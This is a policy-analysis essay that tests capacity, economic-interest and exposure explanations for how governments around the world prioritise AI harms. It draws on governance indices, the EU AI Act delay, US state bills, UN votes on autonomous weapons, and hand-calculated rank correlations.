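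The Global Center on AI Governance hired one local expert in each of 135 countries, according to its *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The experts looked for evidence from November 1, 2023 to September 30, 2025 of frameworks, meaning laws, policies, strategies or guidelines, on topics such as children's rights and fairness. They also looked for signs that the government was carrying them out, such as budgets, oversight bodies or monitoring, and collected more than 68,000 data points in all. Camacol's *Oportunidades y riesgos relacionados con la IA* (2026), a set of slides on the resulting index, lists 17 policy topics and 376 frameworks, and counts 31 countries with no framework at all.

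The Center groups countries into Global North and Global South. It published the topic counts, the scores, the non-binding shares and the South's rate of implementation. The other figures in the table follow from those by simple arithmetic.

| Average per country | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Score out of 100 | 55 | 27 |
| Policy topics with a framework | 11.1 | 4.7 |
| Share of those frameworks that are binding | 58% | 22% |
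| Topics with a binding framework | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| Share with evidence of implementation | about 65% | 45% |
| Topics with evidence of implementation | about 7 | 2.1 |

The 65% is an estimate. The Center reports implementation in 55% of cases worldwide, and the average scores imply that about 39 of the 135 countries are in the North. Those countries would account for roughly half of all cases, which puts their implementation rate near 65%.

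A northern country has frameworks on 2.4 times as many topics as a southern one, but binding frameworks on about six times as many. The capacity explanation predicts this wider gap for binding rules, since they need lawyers, inspectors and courts.

Southern governments are writing about more topics, though. Their average rose from 2.5 topics in the first edition to 4.7 in the second, an increase of 88%, compared with 35% in the North. The absolute gap still widened, because the North added 2.9 topics while the South added 2.2.

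The figures exaggerate the effect of capacity, partly because of the EU AI Act. Eleven of the 15 highest-ranked countries are EU members, including Bulgaria and Latvia as well as Germany and France, and the Act presumably counts towards all of their rankings. Much of the North's lead in binding rules may therefore come from a single law. Bulgaria has strong rules on paper because it belongs to the EU, but its own ministries may be no better at governing AI than Chile's.

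Evidence of implementation also depends on what governments publish. A local expert can find a budget line or an audit report in Norway, but the records of a similar project elsewhere may not be public. The Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025), which uses a different database of AI policies, warns that uneven transparency between countries can leave gaps and biases in the data. Some of the South's 45% is probably due to governments not publishing evidence of implementation.

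The index's overall scores are a poor measure of state capacity. Nigeria scored 45.9 and Singapore 45.2, though few people would expect Nigeria's government to enforce a complicated AI law better than Singapore's. Kyrgyzstan scored 51.6 and South Korea 47.7. According to Camacol, the index also covers civil society's activity and background conditions such as the rule of law, democracy and internet access, and subtracts points for unacceptable uses of AI. A capable government that prefers voluntary rules will score low for that choice. Correlating the total score with state capacity would also be partly circular, because both include the rule of law.

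### Which harms, or how firmly?

The index is more useful for showing which subjects governments address. For each subject, the Center and Camacol report the share of the 135 countries that have a framework on it.

| Topic | Countries with a framework |
|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | 58% |
| AI literacy | 53% |
| Retraining workers | 53% |
| Safety and security | 51% |
| Access to redress | 43% |
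| Children's rights | 41% |
| AI-facilitated misinformation and violence | 36% |
| Labour protection | 29% |
| Environmental effects | 27% |
| Disclosure of governments' own AI systems | 18% |

Some of this order fits the capacity explanation. Many countries already have cybersecurity agencies, and the Global Center on AI Governance found that much of the growth in safety and security rules concerns technical safeguards. Responsibility for deepfakes and online abuse is usually split among police, election officials and platform regulators, and fewer countries have a framework for them.

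For the least common subjects in AI frameworks, the interests of governments and employers explain the gaps better than a shortage of staff does. Disclosure of a government's own AI systems is the least common subject, though publishing a list of them takes much less expertise than writing technical safety rules. Such a list can embarrass the government, and the Center found credible evidence that 35 of the 135 governments had misused AI. Most countries have an environment ministry that could ask data centers how much water and electricity they use, but only 27% of countries have a framework on AI's environmental effects, and 83% of those frameworks are non-binding. Labour ministries that can run a retraining program usually have inspectors as well, yet 72 countries have frameworks on retraining and only 39 on protecting workers. Employers have less reason to oppose retraining than worker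 protections.

These worldwide percentages can't show whether weak states choose different harms from strong ones, but the Center's figures for Africa give better evidence. African governments have the widest coverage on ethics and sustainability, which includes fairness, transparency and human oversight, but the Center found evidence of implementation for only 20% of those frameworks. For labour and skills the figure was 66%, above the world average. The unrounded percentages match 9 of 44 cases and 19 of 29, so a handful of projects could change them substantially.

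African governments give much of their attention to bias and opacity in their written policies, but in practice they mostly train people. An education ministry already knows how to run courses, while few ministries have the skills to check whether an algorithm is fair. Capacity may therefore affect which of its stated priorities a government acts on. However, these governments wanted skills and growth from the start, so they might have carried out the same programs first even with plenty of auditors. The 66% also shows that they can implement a policy when they want to.

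The evidence is stronger on how firmly governments handle harms. Only 21% of Africa's 170 documented cases are binding. That is about 36 cases across 39 countries, or an average of fewer than one topic with an enforceable rule per country.

The index is weakest on frontier risks. None of its 17 topics is loss of control or help with biological weapons. "Safety and security" could include either, but a rule against hacking a chatbot would also count. A country could score well on all 17 topics even if no one in its government could test a model.

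### Readiness indices

Researchers often use indices of AI readiness as a ready-made measure of capacity. The best known is the Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights. Puerta Pereira (2025) explains in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* that the index's 2024 edition measures how ready governments are to use AI in public services. A government could be ready to use AI but poorly equipped to regulate it, or the reverse.

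The 2024 index has about 40 indicators in ten dimensions, which form three pillars: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The score is the average of the pillars, and each pillar is the average of its dimensions. Only one dimension, governance and ethics, is mainly about rules, including privacy law, regulatory quality and accountability. It is one of four dimensions in the government pillar, so it makes up 1/3 × 1/4, or about 8%, of the total. A country with no privacy law and weak regulators could still score well because of its software industry and fast broadband.

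The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index has a similar problem. It scores 174 countries by averaging measures of digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and regulation, so regulation makes up a quarter of each score. Puerta Pereira notes that both indices often rely on broad indicators that are not specific to AI, and that several of the IMF's indicators come from perception surveys.

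Both indices overlap heavily with income and adoption. They count internet access, which also raises Microsoft's AI user share, and the readiness index includes firms' adoption of AI. Their scores would therefore rise with adoption even if a state's ability to govern were unrelated to how many of its people use AI. Statistical controls can't fully solve this, because removing the effect of income from a readiness score may remove most of the score.

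Rankings also depend on who designs them. A governance index from Fudan University in Shanghai puts the United States first and China second (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Report ranks nation second after US*, 2026). The two countries score 53 and 44 on the Global Index on Responsible AI, well behind Brazil and Chile. In a separate report on the Global South, the Center argues that differences in computing power, research, capital, skills and regulatory capacity strongly shape how governments want AI governed. That may be right, but this definition of capability is broad enough to include most of what a rich country can buy. Narrower measures would test the capacity explanation better, such as the number of technical staff at a country's data-protection authority or the fines it has collected.

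### Research strength and central control

In *Destined for Balance?*, Sun and Chen (2025) tried more directly to explain how states govern AI by comparing the United States, China, Germany, France, Singapore, India, Brazil and Russia. They asked why some governments keep control of AI policy at the center while others spread it among local governments, companies and civil society. They considered income per person, strength in AI research and the level of ethical risk as possible causes.

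Sun and Chen used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis because eight countries are too few for ordinary regression. This method treats each cause and outcome as a set to which a country can partly belong. A score of 1 means fully in the set, 0 means fully out, and 0.5 means as much in as out. The researcher chooses the thresholds that turn raw data into scores. Sun and Chen's rounded scores were as follows.

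| State | High income | Strong AI research | High ethical risk | Decentralized governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| China | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Germany | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| France | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Singapore | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| India | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| Brazil | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Russia | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

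Two numbers then show how well a cause accounts for an outcome. For each country, take the smaller of its cause score x and its outcome score y, and add these up:

consistency = Σ min(x, y) / Σ x

coverage = Σ min(x, y) / Σ y

Consistency measures how far countries with the cause also have the outcome, and coverage measures how much of the outcome the cause accounts for. Here the cause is strong research and the outcome is decentralized governance. Adding up the smaller of each country's two scores gives 2.91, while the research scores add up to 3.38 and the governance scores to 3.76. Consistency is 2.91/3.38, or 0.86, which meets the minimum of 0.8 that Sun and Chen required. Coverage is 2.91/3.76, or 0.77.

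They found three combinations that passed.

| Combination | Outcome | Consistency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, strong research | Decentralized | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| High income, weak research | Centralized | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Weak research, high ethical risk | Centralized | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Sun and Chen conclude that income and research strength outweigh ethical risk, but their results suggest that research matters more than income. High income appears in the combinations of conditions for both decentralized and centralized governance, but adding it to strong research changes neither consistency nor coverage. Ethical risk alone has a consistency of 0.65 with decentralized governance and 0.59 with centralized governance. When they raised the required consistency to 0.85, however, high risk joined high income and strong research in the combination for decentralized governance, so the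 influence of risk depends partly on the threshold chosen.

The result is weak evidence against the exposure explanation, because the risk score hardly measures exposure. Sun and Chen built it from incidents that governments reported between 2017 and 2023 and from gender and income gaps in internet access. India's score of 0.94 may partly reflect how many Indian women are offline.

The measure of decentralization is also open to doubt. It includes the number of open AI models, datasets and developer communities, which countries with strong research will have more of, so cause and outcome overlap. By this measure, China is the most decentralized of the eight countries, even though it adopted national rules on deepfakes early.

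Even a perfect version of the study would explain why governments centralize AI policy, not which harms they prioritize, since two governments could both run AI policy from the capital and worry about different harms. Sun and Chen argue that states with weak research concentrate scarce money and expertise in the central government to catch up, which could leave few officials to look for harms. Their explanation for states with strong research depends more on competitive advantage than on government capacity. Private companies do most AI research, so governments with leading companies give them a large part in governance to keep their lead over rivals.

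## Economic and political interests

Economic and political interests give governments reasons to rank some AI harms above others. A government may want to keep its companies' lead in AI, attract data centers, defend against a rival's army or censor its press. These aims sometimes conflict and affect harm priorities in different ways.

### How interests could set priorities

A law requiring developers to test their models mostly affects American and Chinese firms, while a law on biased hiring software affects employers everywhere. A government that wants to protect its AI developers would therefore rather stress how criminals and foreign states might misuse AI than faults in their products.

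Countries without leading developers may avoid strict rules to attract investment. According to GIGA (2025), a research institute in Hamburg, flexible rules help Singapore and the UAE attract talent and corporate money, and Chinese start-ups like Singapore as a base for getting around American trade sanctions. GIGA lists both countries as favouring light regulation, along with the United States, Britain, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and China. It describes Japan, South Korea, Germany and France as more cautious. The two groups overlap in AI use. In the first half of 2025, use ranged from 15.4% in China to 59.4% in the UAE among the light regulators, and from 16.7% in Japan to 40.9% in France among the cautious countries with figures above. The grouping is a judgment, though, and China's place in it is odd given its binding rules on deepfakes.

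Rivalry leads governments to treat another state's AI as the danger. The United States and several allies restrict exports of advanced chips to China, which is building its own chip industry in response. The EU subsidizes chip factories for a similar reason. These governments, like Kenya's, see dependence on foreign suppliers as a harm in itself. Governments that censor the press also have strong reason to worry about political speech from chatbots, but little reason to name their own surveillance as a harm.

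Companies can also press governments directly. In June 2026, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral to a working lunch with the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, to discuss regulation and infrastructure (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). More than 40 civil society groups had to write an open letter before the 2025 Paris summit to ask for a formal channel. The companies' access doesn't prove that they influenced policy, and the same G7 leaders called for AI systems suited to the age of their users, which will cost these companies money.

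### The United States

President Trump's administration gives more weight to national security and America's lead in AI than to harms to individual users. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary system for giving the government access to frontier models before release and ruled out mandatory licences. Three days later, he signed a memorandum on AI in national security that makes adoption one of its four pillars. At a UN meeting in Geneva that July, White House science adviser Katie Strickland spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty.

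The administration has also tried to stop American states from regulating AI. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson et al., 2026) describes a December 2025 order in which Trump told the attorney general to challenge state laws that impede American leadership in AI. States that don't comply may lose federal infrastructure money. AI developers benefit because one lenient national policy is cheaper to follow than dozens of state laws. But Congress doesn't always give the industry what it wants. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

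In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued export controls on advanced chips and on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Within four months, Trump's officials announced that they would rescind the controls, saying the rules burdened American industry and damaged diplomacy. In December 2025 the administration approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

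Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that officials could reverse course so easily because the government had never defined "weaponization", the harm that the chip controls were supposed to prevent. Nobody had to show that the danger had shrunk, so the debate became a negotiation over business. But they also argue that chip controls do little to stop military AI, noting that Chinese firms trained strong models on chips that the controls allowed and that Ukraine's army uses small models on modest hardware. If they are right, an official who cared only about security might have dropped the controls too.

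Security sometimes takes priority over AI companies' interests. In the June memorandum, Trump told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Cameron Kerry, a co-author of the Brookings briefing by Tanner and colleagues, argued in July 2026 that the administration had damaged its own hopes of exporting American AI by embargoing Anthropic's latest models. The contract order and the embargo both fit an interest in military power, but not a policy of serving only AI companies.

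### China

Chinese regulators prioritize threats to political order. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, public chatbots must uphold "core socialist values" and not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state. A company whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. In a 2024 technical document on these services, the national cybersecurity standards committee listed 31 risks in five groups. The first group is violations of core socialist values, followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of personal rights and inaccuracy in sensitive services.

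Chinese regulators say they aim to protect national security, the public interest and citizens' rights, and to promote the healthy development of generative AI. The Communist Party gains control over a new source of information. Chinese companies also benefit, because ChatGPT and other leading American chatbots are not available in China, which leaves the home market to firms such as ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

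Chinese regulators also made concessions to business. Their draft rules of April 2023 required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, a standard that no chatbot could meet. In the final version, three months later, they required only effective measures to improve accuracy. They also exempted research and any system that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. But they kept the rules on political content. If the government had cared most about its companies, it would probably have relaxed those rules too, since they are among the hardest to comply with.

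Chinese officials are also promoting AI use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Control over what chatbots produce may make rapid adoption more acceptable to the Communist Party. Exposure can't explain the content rules, because they came before DeepSeek's release in January 2025 made AI use common. The rules can be partly explained by capacity, since the Cyberspace Administration, which enforces them, had censored websites and social media for years and already had the staff and legal powers.

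### The European Union

The EU has the most detailed binding rules on near-term harms, but in summer 2026 it postponed some of the most important ones. Companies that make or use high-risk AI, such as software for hiring, credit decisions or policing, were due to meet strict duties from August 2, 2026. Lawmakers deferred these duties to December 2027 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The AI Act's transparency rules, which require companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine, took effect in August, so Europeans got protection from some kinds of deception before most of the Act's protection from biased decisions.

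When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it argued that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready and that several member states had not yet appointed regulators. It also wanted to cut companies' costs. The first two reasons fit the capacity explanation, and the third fits the interest explanation.

Lobbying may also have mattered. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first, then proposed a delay four months later. The companies got much of what they had asked for, but late standards would have been a problem even without their lobbying.

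Banks, employers and software makers in Europe gain time and save money, while job applicants rejected by biased software wait longer for the Act's safeguards. The transparency rules fall more heavily on companies that offer chatbots and image generators, and most of the big ones are American. The interest explanation predicts this pattern for a user state. But adding a notice to a chatbot is also much easier than proving that hiring software is fair, so a regulator with no interest in protecting European firms might also have put the transparency rules first.

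The exposure explanation fits this case poorly. AI use in France rose from 40.9% to 49.6% in the year before the delay, but lawmakers still loosened the timetable. The EU's public position didn't change. In Geneva in July 2026, the senior Commission official Roberto Viola warned against a race to the bottom.

### AI bills in American states

The three governments differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters. American states are easier to compare because they share a national market and federal law, and their residents can use the same chatbots and read much of the same news. If their legislatures treat AI differently, the cause is probably something that varies between states.

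Denford and colleagues studied 385 AI bills from all 50 US states. They sorted the bills into three themes: protecting individuals, transparency and trust in information, and responsible governance. They then used qualitative comparative analysis, which Sun and Chen applied to eight countries, to find which combinations of five conditions went with many or few bills. The conditions were population age, income per person, poverty, the governor's party and the party voters lean towards.

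| Outcome | Combinations that led to it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Many AI bills | Younger population and Democratic-leaning voters, or high income and a Democratic governor | New York, California, Illinois |
| Few AI bills | Republican-leaning voters, or older population and low income, or older population and a Republican governor | South Carolina, Montana, West Virginia |
| Many bills protecting individuals | Democratic-leaning voters, high income and high poverty | California, New York |
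| Many transparency bills | Democratic-leaning voters and a Republican governor, with low income or high poverty | Vermont, Nevada, Virginia |
| Many governance bills | High income, with high poverty or a Democratic governor | Colorado, Washington, California |

Denford and colleagues conclude that a lack of money and staff holds some states back, which fits the capacity explanation, while ideological opposition to regulation holds back others that have the means to act. The combinations for transparency bills explain less than a quarter of the outcome.

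The results don't suggest that states avoid regulation to protect local AI developers. California has the most AI developers of any state and is among the most active in proposing AI bills, while Montana and West Virginia have hardly any developers and propose few bills. The differences between states match party more closely than the size of the local AI industry. Party is a political interest only in a loose sense, since a legislator may oppose regulation on principle and gain nothing from it.

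Proposing a bill takes a legislator little effort, so passage is a better sign of priority. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, counted 386 bills and found that 44 of the 114 governance bills (38.6%) had passed by October 2025. The share was 15.5% for transparency bills and lower still for bills protecting individuals. The researchers suspect that governance bills pass because they set up structures within government and have bipartisan support. These bills also cost companies less than, for example, limits on how health insurers use AI.

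Many bills stall in rich, Democratic-leaning states. Denford and colleagues speculate that strong technology industries there persuade legislators to slow bills down, but they have no data on lobbying. A weak business environment was the condition that best accounted for bills not passing. They suggest that legislators get little pressure or expert help when no industry asks for rules. They therefore use the strength of business to explain both passage and delay.

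California's record is better evidence of company influence. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on safety tests for the largest AI models, after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. He said the bill judged models by their size rather than by how risky their use was. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Companies seem to have affected how strict the law was, but they didn't keep frontier risks off the agenda.

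The state studies can't rule out the exposure explanation, because Denford and colleagues didn't include AI use among their conditions. Younger and richer people tend to use AI more, so the age and income of a state's population may partly stand in for AI use. A better test would add an estimate of each state's AI use and check whether AI use still matters among states with the same party, age and income.

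The data have other problems. The researchers give the period as January 2023 to October 2025 in one place and the 2025 sessions in another. They also list Virginia as having a Democratic governor for one theme and a Republican governor for another. They don't report adjusting for how many bills each legislature usually introduces. New York's legislators introduce thousands of bills a year on all subjects, so a high count of AI bills there may not mean they care more about AI.

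### Votes on autonomous weapons

A state's interests in military AI are clearly distinct from its citizens' use of AI, and votes at the United Nations record governments' positions on it. Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. On December 1, 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on them by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained.

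Support seems to have held since then. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reported 163 votes in favour, apparently cast in the Assembly's disarmament committee in autumn 2026 (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

Civilian adoption doesn't explain which 13 states opposed the 2025 resolution or abstained. They include the United States, where about a quarter of working-age people used AI in the first half of that year, and Burundi, in a region where few people do. None of the five countries with the highest use in the figures above (the UAE, Singapore, Norway, Ireland and France) opposed or abstained. But only 7% of UN members did, so there is about a 70% chance that five countries picked at random would include none of them.

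Military AI does better. The table sorts UN members by whether they have a well-known military AI programme, based mostly on GIGA's descriptions and reports from the war in Ukraine.

| | Opposed or abstained | Did neither |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known military AI programme | China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United States | Britain, France, India, South Korea, UAE, Ukraine |
| Other UN members | Argentina, Belarus, Burundi, Nicaragua, North Korea, Poland | 174 states |

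Seven of the 13 states with such programmes (54%) opposed the resolution or abstained, compared with about 3% of the rest. The list of programmes is rough, and anyone who draws it up after seeing the votes may favour the states that fit. North Korea, for example, could reasonably go in the top row, but moving two or three countries would not remove so large a gap. Human Rights Watch's *killer robots un vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) similarly noted that many of the states that opposed or abstained in 2024 were investing heavily in military AI.

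Some countries changed their votes without changing their military programmes. The United States supported the 2024 resolution and opposed the 2025 one, though it had been developing military AI for years before both votes. The main change was the administration. India, Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania abstained in 2024 but neither opposed nor abstained in 2025. Ukraine kept using AI-equipped drones in its war with Russia. The Baltic states and Romania are NATO members close to Russia, and in 2024 they may have been more worried about limits on their defence than about any existing weapons programme.

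On the same day, the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control of nuclear command systems that use AI. Six of the nine states that voted against have nuclear weapons: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Britain and France had not opposed the resolution on autonomous weapons. Their AI use was the same for both votes, so it cannot explain the difference. They had promised with the United States in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions on using nuclear weapons, so they were probably objecting to the Assembly's demands on their arsenals, not to the principle of human control.

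These resolutions are not binding, so a state can vote for one without giving anything up. In the resolution on autonomous weapons, the Assembly only urged the parties to a 1980s convention on conventional weapons to finish the elements of an agreement, with a view to future negotiations. When the convention's 128 parties met in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. The parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

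About 100 states backed the move, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures (Reuters, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). All three governments had also voted against the 2025 resolution. Russia blocked formal negotiations, which any one party can do because the convention works by consensus (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). Opposition is stronger evidence of a state's interests here than support, because many of the supporters have no such weapons to give up.

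### What would refute the interest explanation

After a government makes a decision, analysts can easily find an interest that explains it. The American chip sales benefited Nvidia, but refusing them would have helped the United States compete with China. Because interests could explain either choice, the decision to allow the sales is not evidence that interests drove it.

Such cases are weak evidence. Suppose the EU had a 60% chance of delaying its high-risk rules if the interest explanation were right, and a 50% chance if the capacity explanation were right. After the delay, someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should favour the interest explanation by only 1.2 to 1. If the analyst would have found an interest behind the EU's decision whether or not it delayed the rules, the delay should not change anyone's mind.

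The EU's new deadline of December 2027 will be a better test of the interest and capacity explanations. If the standards are finished and the regulators are in place by then, but lawmakers delay again at industry's request, the interest explanation will become stronger and the capacity explanation weaker. If lawmakers let the duties begin despite objections from European banks and employers, the interest explanation will become weaker, especially if regulators then treat European companies as strictly as American ones.

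In the United States, the strongest evidence against the view that economic and political interests shape which AI harms governments prioritize would be a law that requires developers to test frontier models before release, passed over their opposition and with no advantage over China. In China, it would be binding limits on police use of face recognition, because they would restrict the state itself. It would also seriously weaken this view if states that began building autonomous weapons went on to support a binding treaty on them as often as other states did.

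A single exception would not refute a claim about what governments tend to do. A stricter test would have one group of researchers list each government's interests without seeing its AI policies, and another group rank its priorities among AI harms without seeing the list. If the lists and rankings matched no better than chance across several dozen countries, the explanation would be wrong.

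## Testing the three explanations against each other

Published figures allow a rough test across countries. If AI use leads governments to act on AI harms, countries with more AI users should also have more developed AI rules, so rankings by use and by governance should be similar. Microsoft publishes the widest figures on use, and the Global Index on Responsible AI has the broadest governance scores.

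### A rank correlation by hand

Spearman's formula measures how closely two rankings of the same countries agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

n is the number of countries, d is the difference between a country's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. The result ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. The table shows the calculation for five countries, using Microsoft's user shares for the first quarter of 2026 and the index scores in African Wireless Communications' *AI is advancing faster than governments can protect people* (2026).

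| Country | AI user share | Rank | Index score | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 63.4% | 1 | 45.21 | 5 | −4 | 16 |
| Norway | 48.6% | 2 | 74.66 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ireland | 48.4% | 3 | 71.39 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 47.8% | 4 | 70.32 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 31.3% | 5 | 53.34 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 20)/(5 × 24) = 0, meaning the two rankings are uncorrelated. Without Singapore, the other four countries rank in the same order on both measures, so ρ is 1.

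The result is just as sensitive to which quarter's data is used. Rakt's *La France vient de progresser sur le classement mondial de l’IA* (2026) reported that France had climbed to fourth place worldwide in the second quarter. Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026) put Ireland at 49.9%, France at 49.6% and Norway at 49.4% for that quarter. The three are within half a point of each other, far less than the error in the estimates, but their new order lowers ρ to −0.3 for the five countries and to 0.4 without Singapore.

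A larger sample makes the result more reliable, so the next table adds seven countries, chosen to include poorer ones and several with unusual combinations of AI use and regulation.

| Country | AI user share | Rank | Index score | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 63.4% | 1 | 45.21 | 10 | 81 |
| Norway | 48.6% | 2 | 74.66 | 1 | 1 |
| Ireland | 48.4% | 3 | 71.39 | 2 | 1 |
| France | 47.8% | 4 | 70.32 | 3 | 1 |
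| South Korea | 37.1% | 5 | 47.69 | 8 | 9 |
| United States | 31.3% | 6 | 53.34 | 6 | 0 |
| Japan | 22.5% | 7 | 55.66 | 5 | 4 |
| Brazil | 19.1% | 8 | 63.30 | 4 | 16 |
| China | 16.4% | 9 | 43.58 | 11 | 4 |
| Nigeria | 10.1% | 10 | 45.93 | 9 | 1 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 9.5% | 11 | 51.64 | 7 | 16 |
| Kenya | 8.7% | 12 | 39.53 | 12 | 0 |

The squared differences now add up to 134, and ρ = 1 − (6 × 134)/(12 × 143) = 0.53. Without Singapore, ρ is 0.82. Two unrelated rankings of 12 countries would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.53, positive or negative, about 8% of the time.

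Scores are available for 13 more countries. African Wireless Communications lists the leaders of each region except the Middle East, and Jordan News' *Jordan Ranks Second Regionally and 49th Globally in the Responsible AI Index* gives Jordan's score as 40.46. For all 25 countries, ρ is 0.54. The experts' evidence ends in September 2025, earlier than the period covered by the user shares in the tables, but ρ is also 0.54 with Microsoft's figures for the first half of 2025.

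Use and governance are weakly correlated, but the sample is a poor one for measuring the strength of the correlation. Nearly all 25 countries are in it because they score well for their region. Countries with few users and almost no AI policy are missing, and adding them would probably strengthen the correlation. Adding the UAE, which is also missing, would weaken it, because the UAE has the highest use in the world but is not among the index's top 15.

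The index also measures how many subjects a government covers and how far it carries out its policies, but not which harms it prioritizes. A country with a vague guideline on each of 17 topics can outscore one that strictly enforces a ban on deepfakes and leaves the rest to voluntary codes. Even a perfect correlation would show only that countries with more AI users write more AI policy. The exposure explanation is the narrower claim that these countries rank the harms of AI use higher.

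### The same exercise in Africa

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* rates 13 African strategies on their attention to safety, so its ratings are more relevant to the question. Here are the ratings beside Microsoft's user shares for the first quarter of 2026.

| Safety rating | Countries and their AI user share |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco 11.7%, Nigeria 10.1% |
| Medium-high | Ghana 10.1%, Kenya 8.7%, Ethiopia 7.6%, Rwanda 7.2% |
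| Medium | South Africa 23.1% |
| Low | Egypt 14.8%, Senegal 13.9%, Côte d'Ivoire 13.1%, Zambia 13.1%, Benin 10.1%, Mauritania 10.1% |

The relation is the opposite of what the exposure explanation predicts. The six countries rated low average 12.5%, while the six rated high or medium-high average 9.2%.

Many of these countries tie, so each tied country gets the average of the ranks it shares. The six countries rated low, for example, share ranks 8 to 13, so each gets 10.5. An ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks handles ties properly and gives −0.49. The formula, which is exact only when there are no ties, gives −0.38, based on squared differences that add up to 500.5.

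Nigeria, Ghana, Benin and Mauritania share one pooled estimate with eight other West African countries, and Ethiopia shares another with its neighbours. Without these five, the correlation is −0.60, but only eight countries remain.

Neither number is strong evidence that wider use makes governments less careful, because the ratings are rough and changing a few of them would change the result. Still, a sizable positive relation should not have produced negative numbers. If income is used as a measure of capacity, the ratings don't support the capacity explanation either, since Egypt and Côte d'Ivoire are richer than Rwanda and Ethiopia but have lower safety ratings.

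### Income, Europe and the direction of cause

Income can produce a correlation between AI use and AI governance even if neither affects the other, because it pays for regulators as well as for internet access and schooling. Microsoft reports that 90.1% of people in the Global North have internet access and 70.1% have digital skills, compared with 65.7% and 48.2% in the Global South. It also found that the adoption gap widens sharply where income per person is below $20,000.

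A partial correlation estimates what is left of a relation after allowing for a third variable:

partial ρ = (ρ(use, score) − ρ(use, income) × ρ(score, income)) / √((1 − ρ(use, income)²) × (1 − ρ(score, income)²))

Among the 25 countries, the rank correlation between AI use and the governance index score is 0.54. World Bank estimates of income per person in 2024 have a rank correlation of 0.92 with use and 0.62 with the score. After controlling for income, the correlation between use and the score is about −0.1, so the positive relation between them disappears.

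Income still correlates at about 0.4 with the score after the same adjustment for AI use. That slightly favours the capacity explanation, although the index includes conditions such as the rule of law, which rich countries tend to have. Use and income are so closely correlated that they are hard to separate with only 25 countries. Entrepreneur Middle East's *UAE Ranked Among World's Top AI Hubs in New Stanford Index* reports two useful exceptions, the UAE and Singapore, which use more AI than their income predicts. Neither has a general AI law.

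Another problem is that the European countries share much of their law. Italy, Ireland, France and the Netherlands all apply the EU AI Act, and Norway, which is outside the EU, adopts much EU law as a member of the European Economic Area (EEA). These five countries are therefore not fully independent evidence that high use goes with strong rules. Excluding them leaves 20 countries and lowers the correlation from 0.54 to 0.34. Greece shows the effect of EU membership most clearly. Its user share is 20.8%, less than half of New Zealand's, but it ranks 13th in the world on the index, and New Zealand scores well below it.

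Policy can also raise AI use, as it seems to have done in South Korea, and rules can slow it. Italy's privacy regulator had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks in spring 2023, and Google opened its Bard chatbot to EU users two months after most of the world because Ireland's regulator had raised privacy questions. Any lasting effect must have been small, since Ireland and France are now among the heaviest users.

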